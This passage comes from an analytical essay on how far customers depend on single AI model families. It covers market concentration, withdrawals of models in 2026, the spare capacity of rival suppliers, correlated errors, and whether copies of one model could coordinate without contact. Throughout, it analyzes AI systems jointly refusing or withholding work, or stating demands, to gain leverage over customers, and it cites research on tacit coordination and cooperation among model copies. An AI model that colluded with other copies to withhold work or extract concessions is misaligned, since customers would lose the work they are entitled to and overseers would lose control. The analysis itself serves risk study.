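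Demirer and colleagues, whose paper replaced Fradkin's early analysis, used data on individual firms from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of firms using several models rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent more than 90 percent of their usage to one model. Counting the firms that used only one model, at least three quarters of firms relied on a single model for 90 percent or more of their usage. The researchers concluded that firms were mostly experimenting with extra models rather than depending on them.

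These figures may exaggerate how dependent firms were. Azure didn't sell Claude at the time, so a company that ran GPT models on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud would look as if it used only GPT models. The figures may also understate dependence, because a firm using two GPT models counts as using several models. The data also end before agents accounted for most AI usage. By Menlo Ventures' count, agents now generate 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, and a firm may well use more models for agents than it did for chatbots.

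### One model under several names

The dental firm might buy a phone agent, a bookkeeping tool and a coding assistant from three companies and find that all three products run on Claude. Its accounts would list three suppliers, each with a modest share of its spending. Suppose ten companies of equal size sell such products. The index is 1,000 when counted by seller. If seven of the products run on one model family and three on another, the index counted by family is 70² + 30² = 5,800.

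Buying from several cloud companies can hide a firm's dependence on one AI developer. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. A firm with accounts at all three could keep using Claude if one company's data centers failed, but not if Anthropic withdrew the model everywhere.

It is harder to say how far a model depends on another that helped to train it. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's output. DeepSeek did this openly, using text from its R1 model to train smaller models that started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so it isn't obvious which family the smaller models belong to. This matters less for withdrawal, because a trained model runs without the one whose output it learned from. Losing access to the older model would mainly affect the developer when it trained the next version, though the two models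 might also behave in similar ways.

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers have distilled closed models without permission. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, TechInformed reported. *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports that the US government accused Moonshot in July of covertly distilling Anthropic's model to build Kimi K3. China's Commerce Ministry has said such charges have no factual or legal basis.

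Anthropic made a different kind of accusation in September, claiming that Moonshot had been passing some Kimi users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's own. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such requests, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and mostly to its Opus model. Anthropic believes that Moonshot then used the answers for training. Moonshot declined to comment. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its accusation rests on its own records, so outsiders can't easily check it.

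If the accusation is true, Claude does some of the work that is counted as Kimi's, and those answers would stop as soon as Anthropic closed the accounts. The effect on total shares could still be tiny. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, an article for a Taiwanese news site, pointed out that Moonshot's reliance on Claude depends on the fraction of its requests that it forwarded, which isn't known. According to the same article, the 300,000 requests were observed over ten days, or about 30,000 a day. That would be 0.3 percent of Kimi's requests if it answered 10 million a day, and 30 percent if it answered 100,000.

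### The economy, one firm and one laboratory

These figures describe whole markets, but a refusal or shutdown would affect individual organizations, most of which are less diversified than the market they buy from. The index for API spending is about 4,070. A firm that gives one family 90 percent of its work has an index of at least 8,100, and Demirer and colleagues' data suggest that such firms are common. If half of all firms gave 90 percent of their work to one family and 10 percent to another, and the other half did the reverse, the two families would split the market evenly, but every firm would depend heavily on one of them.

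AI laboratories probably rely on a single model family more than other organizations do, because each has an excellent model of its own and good reasons not to send its research to a competitor. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Favaro and Clark of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's own research body, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, with people still supervising.

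Both numbers come from Anthropic, which sells Claude as a programmer and used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. The 80 percent is a share of the code, not of the effort or judgment behind it. It also doesn't mean that four fifths of the work would stop without Claude, since the engineers who now direct Claude could write code themselves, as they did two years ago. Neither number measures Claude's share of the AI work at Anthropic, which is presumably close to 100 percent.

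An economy-wide index barely reflects this, because Anthropic is one employer among millions. But the work includes building the next Claude, which many other firms will rely on. The 26 percent figure and how fast it grows are therefore better guides to where a joint refusal would have the most effect than Anthropic's 55 percent share of API spending.

### The share of critical work

None of these sources measures each family's share of the tasks whose loss would do the most harm. A token or a dollar counts the same whether it goes to a hospital's drug checks or to role-play. Suppose a family does 10 percent of all AI work but 60 percent of the fraud checks at banks, and every supplier can expand by half. If that family became unavailable, the others could do 135 percent of the total AI work needed (0.9 × 1.5), so the family would not seem pivotal. However, they could do only 60 percent of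 the fraud checks (0.4 × 1.5). They could move chips over from less urgent work, but the banks would still need models that they had tested for the job.

Spending and router data contain little information about models that companies run on their own hardware, or about how much AI work Google does inside its own products. There is also no count of how many products run on another company's model without disclosing it. A regulator could collect much of this missing information by asking hospitals, banks and utilities which model family performs each critical task, including tasks done inside software they buy, and which second model they have tested for it.

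## What happens when a widely used model is withdrawn

A firm can only guess how well its backup model will work until it loses its main one. Since 2023, governments and companies have withdrawn widely used AI models, or announced that they would, often enough to give some evidence of how customers cope.

| What customers lost, or expected to lose | Notice | How long it lasted | What they could still use |
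|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | Almost none | Four weeks | GitHub Copilot, Claude, Bard |
| ChatGPT's website, November 2025 | None | Three hours | ChatGPT's mobile apps, OpenAI's API |
| Claude at the Pentagon, from February 2026 | Six months | Still in force in October | Claude during the phase-out, then other makers' models |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None | 18 days | Every other Claude model and all rival models |
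| OpenAI's models in the coding tool Cursor, November 2026 | 11 weeks | OpenAI dropped the plan | Other makers' models |

In each of these cases, customers had a close substitute or months to prepare. A supplier would have the most leverage if everyone lost a whole model family at once and without warning, which did not happen in any of them.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, it received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, available only to a small group of security and infrastructure organizations. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including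 Anthropic's own foreign staff. A company can't easily enforce a nationality rule on a cloud service that all its customers share (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening.

The government feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, researchers at Amazon had used the model to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws.

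The models came back in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30 the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Customers didn't get quite the same service back, because new safeguards sent some cybersecurity questions, and for a while some routine coding tasks, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

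The best evidence of what people used in the meantime comes from a blog post titled *Quantitative Analysis*, which tracked each model maker's share of the tokens customers sent through OpenRouter.

| Maker | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
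| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| All makers, trillions of tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

The post concludes that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost. But the timing of Z.ai's rise fits the June 16 release of its new model, GLM-5.2, better than it fits the suspension. From June 13 to 15, the first three days without Fable 5, customers used Z.ai's older GLM-5.1 less than they had before. Z.ai's traffic then jumped from 50 billion tokens on June 15 to 231 billion on the day it announced GLM-5.2. The table also exaggerates Z.ai's rise because its zeros leave out GLM-5.1, which had been processing about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2 percent of the total.

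Anthropic's traffic fell after Fable 5 was suspended, but two weeks later it was still about a fifth higher than before the model's release. Its models processed about 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week of June, 5.95 trillion in the week of the launch and 5.63 trillion in the last week of the month. The data don't track individual users, but the simplest explanation is that most people who lost Fable 5 went back to the Claude models they had been using a few days earlier.

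Companies that sell access to many models encouraged people to go further. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, a post by the maker of a coding agent, recommended GPT-5.5 and three open-weight models within days. In Kilo's own comparison, GPT-5.5 had performed about as well as Fable 5 when allowed to reason at length. MiniMax M3, one of the open-weight models, cost about a fortieth as much as Fable 5 but solved 59 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 80.3 percent for Fable 5. Kilo reported that M3 had become the third most popular model among Kilo's users on OpenRouter since the suspension. Across all of OpenRouter, however, MiniMax's share fell.

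The withdrawal of Fable 5 was an easy test of whether a model can be replaced. Few firms could have rebuilt much of their work around it in three days, and *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the research firm Forrester judged the direct losses to be limited for that reason. Opus 4.8 remained available from Anthropic, which could run it on the chips that Fable 5 had been using. Rivals therefore didn't need spare capacity to fill the gap, but they would have needed a great deal if Anthropic had withdrawn every Claude model.

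Even this switch could take some work. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, warned that internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems might call the suspended models even though nobody had chosen them, especially if the software always picked the newest version. It also advised clients to check whether their promises to customers, data rules and testing procedures allowed Opus 4.8 instead. If the dental-software firm had one engineer and no list of which agents used which model, making that list could take longer than changing the setting.

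Some customers couldn't count on another American company either. OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models more widely in July only after a preview that the government had required. The two companies' best new models were subject to the same authority in the same month, so a second vendor was less useful as a backup. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the sudden loss of Fable 5 reportedly renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology.

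### What people did without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored it about four weeks later. Economists have studied how the block affected programmers, because much of their work is publicly recorded on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared professional GitHub users in Italy with those in Austria and France, more than 8,000 in all. On the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organization were about half as likely to release a new version of their software as they would otherwise have been. The difference had disappeared by the third working day. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose in Italy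 at the same time, so developers may have released less partly because they spent time getting around the ban.

That result didn't hold up well when the two economists replaced the paper with Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covers more than 36,000 users and the first four working days without ChatGPT. They found no systematic change in experienced developers' overall output, although these developers did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two working days than they would have been with ChatGPT. The economists think that checking and correcting ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing them down.

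*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. During the ban, Italian developers' productivity fell by 6.4 percent relative to that of French and Portuguese developers, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 percent. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short a window because developers design, write, test and revise software over weeks. That seems right, but the two studies also used different comparison countries and counted different actions, so the shorter window may not explain the whole difference.

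If the larger estimate is correct, a firm with 50 developers would have lost the output of about three of them. It might have paid something to avoid that, but it wouldn't have been desperate. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout the ban, as did Claude and Google's Bard. ChatGPT was also less than six months old, and its users still wrote most of their own code. The dental firm, whose agents write nearly all of its code, would lose far more than 6.4 percent of its output if it had nothing to replace them.

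In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep a diary. They chose people who scored high on a scale of dependence, and most were students, so the results are weak evidence about the average worker. Some participants put tasks off until they could use a model again. Others abandoned tasks, accepted lower quality or worked overtime. One student stopped polishing her emails to her professor. Another said she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

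Much of this work could wait, so withdrawing a model for a few days gives a supplier less leverage. But all ten participants said that relying on AI had held back their skills, and a junior developer called himself a developer "who can't even catch a bug". If this is common, the longer people use the models, the less able they become to do the work themselves. Some participants did turn to colleagues for help, and two found them more useful than the AI.

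### The Pentagon's six months

The Pentagon depended on Claude more heavily than most customers did. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, Claude had until recently been the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. If one supplier does all the work, its share in the headroom formula is 100 percent, and it is pivotal no matter how many chips its rivals have. Anthropic's rivals had excellent models in early 2026, but those models couldn't replace Claude on classified work until the Pentagon let them into its classified systems.

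Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies on February 27, 2026, to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the armed forces would "never be held hostage" by technology companies (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). On March 5 the Pentagon formally labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Reuters, 2026) reported the decision and cited a source who said the military was using Claude in operations in Iran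 at the time.

By May 1, nine weeks after Trump's order, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. These agreements didn't mean that the Pentagon had eight working replacements, and in October the Research Service still listed the difficulty and cost of switching models among its questions for Congress. But in those nine weeks, Anthropic had gone from sole supplier to one that the Pentagon could plan to do without.

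According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services also said they were phasing out Claude, and the agency that runs government-wide purchasing removed it from its lists. On March 26, a federal judge in California blocked the order to civilian agencies and one version of the designation, and the purchasing agency put Claude back. The same judge struck down that version for good on August 27. An appeals court in Washington upheld a second version on September 25, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its own systems.

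Hegseth's remark suggests he saw the dispute as a supplier's attempt to use leverage. If so, the attempt failed even though the supplier was close to pivotal, probably mainly because Anthropic never stopped the service. Fortune (2026) reported that the two sides had discussed a "smooth transition" in case they couldn't agree, and Trump's order gave the military six months of continued use. The Pentagon could therefore look for replacements while still using Claude. If Anthropic had switched Claude off in the classified cloud on February 27, the Pentagon would have faced weeks with no approved substitute, or only a very new one, during military operations. The government would also have had much stronger reasons to punish the company.

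Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million, because its annual revenue rate was $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion by May. The designation frightened some defense contractors into dropping Claude, but Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States the day after Trump's order. Anthropic could therefore hold out easily, but the Pentagon had little reason to give in because it could find eight other suppliers in nine weeks.

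### A cutoff that never came

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several makers. SpaceX, which also owns the maker of the Grok models, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026. On August 28, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12, the latest date its contract allowed, and would give it no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow OpenAI's terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

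OpenAI's decision to stop supplying models to Cursor posed only a modest threat to existing work. Cursor said that OpenAI's models handled about 5 percent of its users' traffic, so its other suppliers would have needed to handle only a little over 5 percent more traffic to replace them. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5 on every plan. Programmers who wanted to keep using OpenAI's models could also have paid OpenAI directly and connected their accounts to Cursor, according to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

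Losing access to OpenAI's future models was probably the larger threat to Cursor. OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra, and a coding tool without the newest models may lose programmers to one that has them. This kind of leverage grows over months, as long as the supplier's next model is better than anyone else's.

On November 12, OpenAI extended the service without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2, it signed a new agreement with SpaceX. SpaceX, which had renamed the tool Grok Build, got access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and OpenAI got stronger protections over how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company has published the terms, so it isn't clear how much OpenAI gained from its threat.

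Clubic reports the news site TechCrunch's guesses about why OpenAI changed its mind. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and may have wanted the revenue, and SpaceX may have hoped to sell OpenAI computing power. If so, the companies depended on each other, and Emerson's theory would predict a bargain. Anthropic's prospectus shows how large such mutual dependence can be. According to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026), Anthropic's five biggest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue from January to September 2026, and 48 percent of its revenue came through its cloud partners, mainly Amazon and Google.

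Smaller customers have to rely on notice. The Next Web observed that European rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave, but not customers whose provider drops them. Providers usually give notice when they retire a model. In June 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 in its API on December 11. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warned that OpenAI would not redirect requests automatically, so any program still calling those models would get an error. Most programs need only a new model name and a check of a few settings, but a customer that has trained its own version of GPT-5 loses that version on the same day and must train another.

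Retiring a model can also raise customers' costs without anyone making a demand. The successor that OpenAI recommends for GPT-5 mini costs $1 per million input tokens instead of $0.25, and $5 per million output tokens instead of $2. But customers may be able to use OpenAI's cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, which costs less than GPT-5 mini did, or another maker's small model. Six months is enough time for most firms to test these alternatives.

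### How much more work rivals could do

Applying the headroom formula to a whole model family requires estimating how much more work rival suppliers could take on. Providers don't publish their spare capacity, but their growth during 2026 gives a minimum. A supplier that grew by a third in three weeks could take on at least that much more work in that time.

In OpenRouter's June data, makers other than Anthropic processed about 19.4 trillion tokens in the first week and 26.4 trillion in the last, a rise of 36 percent in three weeks. By a rough calculation, if rivals can expand by that much, a family is pivotal only if its share is above 0.36/1.36, or about 26 percent. Anthropic's share never passed 21 percent, so its rivals on OpenRouter could probably have replaced the whole Claude family within three weeks, at least in number of tokens.

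Individual suppliers can expand much faster. Traffic to Z.ai's models rose from 50 billion tokens on June 15 to 600 billion on June 17, about three quarters of what all the Claude models were processing on OpenRouter each day.

OpenRouter is a small part of the market, and suppliers with room for its extra traffic may not have room for everyone's. To replace Anthropic across the whole API market, its rivals would need to expand by 122 percent, or by about 61 percent if Claude's tokens cost twice as much as theirs. Growth of 36 percent falls short of both figures, but it is only a minimum, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic is pivotal.

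OpenAI's summer discounts are a second clue to whether it had spare capacity. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* covers July 27 to August 14, when two of OpenAI's smaller models, Terra and Luna, were 60 and 90 percent off for most of the period. Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold. Their combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent, and about three quarters of that gain came from other makers. OpenAI probably had some spare capacity in late July, at least for small models, because a company with no chips to spare would hardly have cut prices so far.

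The discounts also show that many customers can switch within days when given a reason. Most of them switched back or stopped just as easily. Of the more than 100,000 customers who tried the discounted models, about 32 percent were still using them in the six days after the offer ended. Those who stayed were heavy users, since total use of the two models was 38 percent higher in those days than during the offer. OpenAI had also permanently cut its list prices on July 30, so even these customers might not have stayed at the old price.

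The most capable models seem to be scarcer than ordinary ones. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic planned to let subscribers spend only half of their usage allowance on it and to charge separately for more, though after complaints it extended full access until July 12. This may have been a way to raise revenue, but a company without enough chips to serve everyone who wanted its best model would do the same. Suppose rivals could double their output of ordinary AI work but could do only 20 percent more of the hardest work. A family would then be pivotal if it did more than 50 percent of the ordinary work or more than about 17 percent of the hardest work.

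The largest source of extra capacity might be the data centers that ran the withdrawn models. Clubic, again citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. If other model makers rented those machines, they would gain capacity within months, but very little on the first day.

### Hours, weeks and months

Only replacements that are already running help within hours. On November 18, 2025, people who tried to open ChatGPT in a browser got error messages from about 3:30 to 6:40 a.m. Pacific time, the middle of the working day in Europe. OpenAI traced the errors to a bad update by an outside network company, and Oh and colleagues note that they were part of a large outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. OpenAI's mobile apps and API kept working, so the dental firm's sales staff could have used their phones, and its invoicing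 agents would have kept running.

That outage cut off one route to a provider but left its models running. It still matters for multi-homing, because a customer who reaches two model families through the same network company could lose access to both at once. A firm's gateway can create the same risk.

However, most firms lose little from a few hours without AI. If AI work is worth $80,000 a month to the dental firm, that is about $110 an hour, so three hours without it would cost about $330 even if none of the work could wait. A hospital that relies on a model to check prescriptions might lose much more, and a bank might have to choose between stopping payments and letting fraud through. A supplier's leverage in the first few hours therefore comes almost entirely from customers like these, which can't wait or switch immediately.

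A customer's losses add up over the weeks it takes to replace a model, so the most it should concede depends largely on how long that takes. In VentureBeat's survey, some companies had replaced a model with almost no effort, while more than a third had needed over a month. If companies in that slower group had depended on Fable 5, its suspension would have ended before they had a replacement ready. The Pentagon also needed more than a month, with nine weeks between the order and the new agreements.

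Most of the leverage from a sudden stop should be gone after several months, since that gives customers time to test other models, authorities time to approve them, and other companies time to rent the idle chips. A supplier could stay powerful for longer if its next model is far better than its rivals', as Cursor's users might have found, or if its customers have forgotten how to do the work without AI and don't trust any other model to do it.

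Bargaining also takes time. Anthropic and the government took 18 days to agree on Fable 5's return, and OpenAI and SpaceX took 96 days to get from the first notice to a new contract. The Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated for months before the break and still hadn't settled when the appeals court ruled in September. A supplier whose leverage lasts a few hours doesn't have time to negotiate like this. It would have to state its demand before it stopped work, as the AI systems do in the hospital example from *Safety Cases*, and the hospital could then start preparing a substitute.

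## Whether copies of one model, or models from different makers, act together

Customers who lost access to a model in 2026 could switch because other models kept working. Switching helps much less if the substitutes tend to stop when the original does. Instances that refuse work gain leverage only if other copies of the model also refuse.

The dental firm's agents could act alike in three ways. Two agents from different vendors might misread the same tax rule and send the same wrong invoices. Both might choose nine o'clock on Monday to chase late payers, without any contact, because it is the obvious time. Or each might refuse a task because it expected the other to refuse. A shared mistake would cost the firm money, but nobody could offer to end it in exchange for something. Withholding work to win a concession requires matching choices or deliberate cooperation.

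### The same mistakes

Models from different makers make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong, since two good models agree on most questions just by being right. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which has answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, this happened 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random picks. On a Hugging Face leaderboard of 349 open models, where most questions have nine wrong options, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

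Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, or the answer key is wrong, capable models will tend to choose the same option whoever made them. This may partly explain why more accurate models had more errors in common, even when their makers and architectures differed. Models from the same maker also agreed more, by about 7 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points on HELM, after allowing for accuracy. Distillation could add to the overlap.

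A Google model and a model from a company called Writer were nearly identical, giving the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Buying both would have given a customer almost no protection against either model's errors.

Shared errors make one vendor's model less reliable at checking another's. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked some wrong answers as right because it had made the same mistake. They also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75 to the 20th power) would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none, roughly the share expected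 if only five or six firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of this agreement between firms is legitimate, because competent recruiters should agree about weak applicants.

Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech between 2020 and 2022, before today's language models. Competing systems failed or succeeded on the same cases more often than independent systems would have.

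### A risk that more agents can't remove

As with refusals among copies of a model, adding agents averages out their individual quirks but not the ones they share. Suppose each of N agents has a quirk in its behavior with variance σ², and the quirks of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is N variances of σ² plus N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², counting each pair in both orders. Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

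[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks toward zero. But ρσ² does not contain N, so no number of extra agents can reduce it.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated these quantities for language models that trade a stock. Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between the stock's price and its true value, the stock's recent price movement, its volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. They then removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, because any sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value. Finally, they measured how closely what was left of the trades moved together for each of the 21 pairs of models.

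Pairs of more capable models had more correlated remainders, whether capability meant people's ratings of chatbot answers or scores on a difficult exam. Sharing a provider had no statistically significant effect on the correlation. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and the covariance between two models' remainders (ρσ²) was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Averaging seven such models would reduce the variance to about 0.012, compared with 0.003 for seven independent models. Adding more models could not reduce it below 0.010, which is about the variance from averaging two independent models.

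The finding that capability matters more than the provider would undermine the case for buying from several vendors, but the evidence for it is thin. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs and one unusual model could considerably affect the result. The provider result is weaker still, because the paper's appendix lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and any seven of those include just three pairs from the same company. That is far too few to rule out a provider effect, and Kim and colleagues, who had many more models, did find one. The remainders also aren't necessarily errors, because two models may both be right to take an analyst's view into account.

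Ross and colleagues also simulated markets with one stock, in which models from a single family traded alongside noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value as the models' share of traders rose. They then gave every model the same commentary in every round, claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In markets made up entirely of models, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders. Real markets have many stocks, traders who adapt and rules that limit losses, so the size of this effect may not carry over.

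A mix of vendors might have helped in that simulation, but Ross and colleagues didn't test one. Their theory implies that it would have helped only in part. The theory divides the agents' quirks into those shared by a model family, those caused by circumstances that affect every agent, and each agent's own noise. Suppose these make up 30, 20 and 50 percent of the variance. In a very large group from one family, the noise averages out and 50 percent remains. If the group is spread evenly over five families, the family part falls from 30 percent to 6, so 26 percent remains. Adding more vendors could not bring the total below 20 percent. For refusals, this means that using several vendors protects customers against a disposition peculiar to one family, but not against a news story or message that prompts every family to refuse.

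*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyzes fleets of agents that share one model. The paper, by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, shows mathematically that the average loss in the worst cases cannot fall below a certain minimum, however large the fleet grows. Dividing the fleet into separate segments limits how far a fault can spread but does not lower that minimum. To lower it, a firm would have to depend less on the shared model or prevent the harmful action in advance.

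Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that respond to one another, which could turn a few refusals into many. In a simple version of this effect, each agent would refuse 2 percent of the time on its own. If each also adds half of the group's average refusal rate to its own, the average settles at 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 percent. If each adds nine tenths, the average settles at 20 percent. Nagaraj and Lee note that agents might defer to one another more under stress. Their parameters are illustrative, so the work describes how joint behavior could arise but does not estimate how likely it is.

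### Choosing alike without contact

Copies of a model could settle on a day to stop work without communicating, if they all wanted to stop and all knew that they needed to pick the same day. Similarly, two people who lose each other in Paris and can't phone might both go to the Eiffel Tower.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in 16 language models and 301 people in the United States. They set 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a color. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. The researchers offered others a reward either for matching an unseen partner's answer or for giving a different one. They gave each model every task 50 times in separate conversations, so the copies had no contact. The table shows how often two answers matched.

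| Who answered | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Models give similar answers even without an incentive to match, and their answers become more similar when matching is rewarded. Asked for any positive number, the models chose 1 about 6 percent of the time, but they chose it 79 percent of the time when matching answers earned a reward. Even models from different makers matched more often than people did.

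These match rates give a rough range for how many copies would agree on one answer. If a fraction p of the copies gives the most popular answer, the chance that two copies match is between p² and p. A match rate of 72 percent therefore means p is between 72 and about 85 percent on average. Among 1,000 copies trying to choose the same city, roughly 720 to 850 would name the same one without communicating.

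The dental firm's agents are in a much worse position to match. The researchers told the models that another model was answering the same question and that a match would earn a reward. An agent preparing an invoice has no reason to think that other copies are deciding whether to stop work, or that it should choose a day. Copies also matched less often when Ballestero and colleagues gave them different personas, and the firm's invoicing and phone agents have different instructions, histories and tasks. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its written reasoning considerably but had little average effect on its answers.

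The models' difficulty in choosing differently from one another may matter more in practice. If a major model family stopped working and thousands of agents each needed a backup supplier, many copies of one model might choose the same supplier, even if each would do better with one the others hadn't picked. Models that reason at length before answering were better at choosing differently, so this weakness may fade.

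### Cooperating on purpose

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists use to study cooperation. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate.

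Copies of one model may be able to avoid mutual defection. Suppose both players would otherwise defect, and one believes that if it switches to cooperation, the other will switch too with probability b. Switching then earns it 2b points on average, compared with 1 point for defecting, so switching is better when b is above one half. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning because the first player's choice is only evidence about the second player's choice, not a cause of it.

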